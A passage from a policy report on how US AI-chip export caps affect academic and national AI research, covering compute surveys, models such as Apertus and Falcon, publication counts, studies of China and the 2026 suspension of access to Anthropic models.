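| Alps, the Swiss research computer | 10,752 GH200s | 6 times |
| Cluster for frontier models | 100,000 GB200s | 150 times |

The caps would therefore not have restricted ordinary academic research, though each purchase would have needed a certificate. Public universities may have been an exception. BIS counted each purchase against the allowance of the buyer's ultimate parent, and it isn't clear whether universities owned by the same state would each have had their own allowance.

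The current rules are harder on small laboratories in the five countries that BIS added in November 2026, where even one server seems to need a licence. Universities in much of the Gulf have been in this position since 2023.

### Most academics are short of chips anyway

In April 2024, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in several countries (*$100K or 100 Days*, 2024). Respondents typically had between one and eight GPUs for days at a time. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's computers at three out of five or lower, and some waited two or three days for a turn. Only 10% could use H100s. Many used the RTX 3090, a gaming card that the chip rules don't cover.

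A professor at a liberal arts college in the United States, the country with the most chips in the world, had four of these cards in a desktop computer and no cluster. At the other extreme, a Swiss respondent expected Swiss universities to share about 10,000 H100-class chips, nine months before BIS capped chip exports to Switzerland. For both researchers, access to computing power depended on whether somebody had paid for a shared machine.

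One survey respondent, from Oman, said that "finding GPUs in the Middle East is challenging". American licence requirements may have contributed, since BIS had extended them to much of the region five months earlier, but the respondent didn't give a reason. The survey had only 50 volunteers, so it can't show how common the problem was.

A national pilot programme to help academics in the United States supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). Foreign universities need similar programmes from their own governments, and an exemption from licensing doesn't fund those programmes.

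### Apertus: a national model on a public computer

Apertus, an open language model from Switzerland, is one of the clearest examples of a large model trained outside industry. Two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed it with the national supercomputing centre. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, and *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes it as the first model of that size from academia.

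The developers didn't have to buy chips for the model. *Apertus* (2025) reports that they received a grant of computing time on Alps. Alps had been running since September 2024, before the caps. The developers trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes.

Under the Diffusion Rule, a Swiss institute starting with no chips could have bought enough in one year to train Apertus without needing a licence. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so training Apertus took about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, one-sixteenth of the rule's threshold for controlled models. At 40% of their peak speed, 1,699 H100s would do this in about three and a half months if they were used for nothing else.

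The team needed more than chips. Alps is a general scientific computer, and the engineers had to remove storage bottlenecks and stabilise the connections between processors before it could handle such a long training run. Staff from Nvidia and the computer maker HPE helped write up the work. A capped country with 1,699 new H100s but no one with this experience would probably have taken much longer.

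### Falcon and the Gulf's other models

The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B in September 2023, when it was one of the largest open models. The institute's researchers trained it on up to 4,096 A100s rented from Amazon's cloud. If they had bought that many chips instead, the order would have fitted within the small-order allowance.

Falcon 180B is weak evidence about the effect of licences, because BIS didn't require them for chip exports to the Emirates until two months after the model's release, and the institute rented chips, so it didn't need to import any. The model does show that a country with money could produce a large model before it had large data centres.

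A later Emirati model needed even less hardware. In 2025 the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, also in Abu Dhabi, released K2 Think, which its researchers built by further training an open model from Alibaba. By then the Emirates had promised Washington that they would cut AI ties with China, but anyone could still download a Chinese model.

Most countries that want a national model do something similar. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that adapting an open model to a national language or a particular field costs a few million dollars. At Harithas's price of $25,000 each, $5 million would buy 200 H100s, about an eighth of the small-order allowance.

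### Frontier models are a different matter

The caps would have mattered most to anyone in the middle tier who wanted to compete with OpenAI or Google. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a cluster of 100,000 chips as the working unit of frontier computing in 2026. Such a cluster costs $3–5 billion and needs 130 to 180 MW of power. A middle-tier company would have needed validated status to buy one, and separate US permission to use it for a model above the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold.

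Exemption has not produced many frontier developers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses Epoch AI's list of notable models, which Epoch selects for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or high citation rates. The United States produced 50 of these in 2025 and China 30. South Korea came third with five, while Canada, France and the United Kingdom had one each. A model with authors in two countries counts for both.

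South Korea's five models also show that models and chips can be counted in different countries. LG's AI laboratory made four of them, although South Korea had no major publicly known cluster of AI chips in operation as late as June 2026. LG may have used smaller or publicly unknown clusters at home, or rented chips abroad.

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state besides the United States and China is on a credible path to building frontier models independently. That includes all 18 exempted allies. Their reasons are mostly cost, electricity and a shortage of people who know how to build such models. The price of a final training run has grown by a factor of about 3.5 each year since 2020, and they expect single runs to cost over a billion dollars by 2027.

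Better algorithms work in the other direction. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. If that pace had continued through the three years of the caps, a country at the end of 2027 could have matched a model from the start of 2025 with less than a twentieth of the computing power. A capped country could have kept building older generations of models but would have struggled to catch up with the newest.

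### Where the researchers are

Research papers are spread more widely than notable models. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, reprints a count by *The Economist* of papers at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, by the country where the first author works:

| Country | Place under the Diffusion Rule | NeurIPS papers, 2025 | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Arms-embargoed | 2,152 | 30 |
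| United States | Home country | 1,810 | 50 |
| South Korea | Exempted | 244 | 5 |
| United Kingdom | Exempted | 230 | 1 |
| Germany | Exempted | 210 | None listed |
| Singapore | Middle tier | 157 | None listed |
| Canada | Exempted | 140 | 1 |
| Switzerland | Middle tier | 129 | None listed |
| France | Exempted | 103 | 1 |
| Australia | Exempted | 86 | None listed |

Singapore and Switzerland, with about 15 million people between them, had more papers than France and Australia combined. They also have the most AI researchers and developers per person in the world, according to Stanford HAI. Neither country was exempt from the caps, but BIS did not enforce them, so neither had needed an exemption by the time its researchers wrote those papers.

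China's position is more striking because it had faced chip controls for three years. Stanford HAI finds that China leads in AI publications and citations, and that it produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. The controls may still have slowed its research, but not enough to stop it from gaining ground by this measure.

Chen and colleagues also compared countries by the share of their papers that were in the top fifth for computing power in a given year. The share was highest for papers involving China, at 30.4%. It was also clearly above 20% for Canada, the United States, Japan and the Emirates, but below 20% for Israel, Spain and Switzerland. Both the exempted and the middle-tier countries include some above 20% and some below. But authors often work with partners abroad, so a paper counted for the Emirates may have used chips in California.

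More computing power made little difference to a paper's influence. The fifth of papers with the most computing power had 84–90% of the total in each year from 2020 to 2023, but only 27–32% of the citations. After adjustment for topic, year and team size, ten times the computing power was associated with a rise of about 3.5 percentile points in citations. This suggests that a university with fewer chips than its rivals can still do well-regarded work.

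A lasting shortage of chips could change what a country's researchers study before it changes how many papers they publish. Papers on AI agents, programming models and the training of language models used the most hardware, while those on grammar or sentiment used much less.

### What the studies of China can tell us

Chip rules seem to have changed AI research in China to some extent. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that after the October 2022 controls, Chinese researchers focused relatively more on methods that save computing power, such as compressing models, running them more efficiently and fine-tuning only a small part of each one.

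They also measured how often developers copied open language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub to work on them. Around major American policy announcements, the weekly rate rose by 0.143 copies per project for projects linked to China and by 0.012 for those linked to the United States. The gap was widest around the announcements that directly restricted advanced chips.

The timing is consistent with the controls having pushed Chinese developers towards open and efficient models, but it doesn't prove that they did. China's government had promoted open-source software since at least 2015, and interest in language models was rising quickly for other reasons. *Hardware Restrictions and AI Competition*, a 2026 conference paper, has a similar problem. It finds that AI benchmark scores rose after successive rounds of restrictions, but scores were rising in those years anyway.

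Little of this applies directly to Malaysia, Poland or Switzerland. Chinese companies responded to controls that lasted for years, and they had a huge home market and state support. Middle-tier buyers faced four months of uncertainty in 2025. If the caps had lasted, a small country would more likely have used the efficient methods that Chinese developers had already published than developed its own.

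Jin and colleagues found that American and Chinese researchers use Chinese open models at broadly similar rates, so there is no obvious reason why a laboratory in Kuala Lumpur would avoid them. Some other countries were moving closer to China in research long before the chip tiers, which could at most have strengthened the trend. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) compares three decades of joint papers and citations with what would be expected by chance. It finds that Britain and Germany have grown closer only to the United States, many other European countries to both the United States and China, and developing countries only to China.

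### Did researchers move?

Stanford HAI finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. The country still has more AI talent than any other, but it is attracting newcomers at the lowest rate in over a decade. This suggests that researchers are not moving to where the chips are, since the United States has most of the world's AI computing power.

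Chip controls are an unlikely cause because the decline began long before them. Political tension is a more likely cause for Chinese researchers in particular. *Building a Wall Around Science* uses CVs and publication records from researchers in many sciences to compare how more and less affected groups changed over time. Ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes, and 4% less likely to stay in the country after graduating. The productivity of ethnically Chinese researchers already in the United States fell by 8–11%.

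Those results reflect the whole US-China dispute, including suspicion of individual scientists, not just hardware rules. The tiers did not bring comparable suspicion on Polish or Indian researchers, so the figures can't be used to estimate how the caps would have affected them.

### Renting, and who can afford it

Researchers don't have to move when chips go elsewhere, because they only need a connection to them. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out that governments can physically withhold chips, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are easy to share. A researcher in Jakarta can therefore have the results of work done on a controlled chip by the next day, wherever the chip is.

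Money is the main obstacle to renting for academics. In the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Owning the hardware is also cheaper for groups that use it constantly. A server with eight A100s cost under $200,000, while reserving a similar one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. A licence rule that made a university rent instead of buy could have more than tripled its computing costs, though the purchase price doesn't include electricity or staff.

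The National Science Foundation workshop found that sensitive datasets are very hard to share between institutions, which also rules out many rented machines. A hospital's researchers may need their own server even if they can afford cloud computing.

Researchers can also pay to use a company's finished model over the internet, which requires no chips of their own. But they can't examine or change the model itself, as the workshop report notes. In June 2026 it became clear that they could also lose access overnight.

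### The models that disappeared in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the order covered people in allied countries and foreigners working legally in the United States. Officials had reportedly learned of a way to bypass the models' safeguards, which exposed the models' ability to find and exploit software flaws.

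Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Companies that had built them into their work had to stop mid-task. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners for Mythos, the more specialised model, along with Anthropic's foreign employees. Foreign users got Fable back on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

The order treated exempted allies and middle-tier countries alike. Laboratories in Paris, Mumbai and Boston all lost access to the models. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. For nearly three weeks, researchers whose experiments depended on Fable could not finish or repeat them, regardless of how many chips their countries were allowed to buy.

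BIS has since removed the Diffusion Rule's special category for model weights, but that probably doesn't prevent another order like the one in June. Woodward and Rogoyski trace that order to the general law behind all US export controls, which is still in force.

Researchers who run an open model such as Apertus on their own machines don't face this risk, because nobody can switch off a copy they already have. They could still lose access to future models. In July 2026, Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open models, and Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta were among the companies that publicly defended open models. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep copies of the weights they have lawfully obtained, and enough hardware to run them.

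They estimate that such hardware for a government's sensitive work would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. The lower end of that range would have fallen within the small-order exception, which allowed about $42 million worth of H100s a year.
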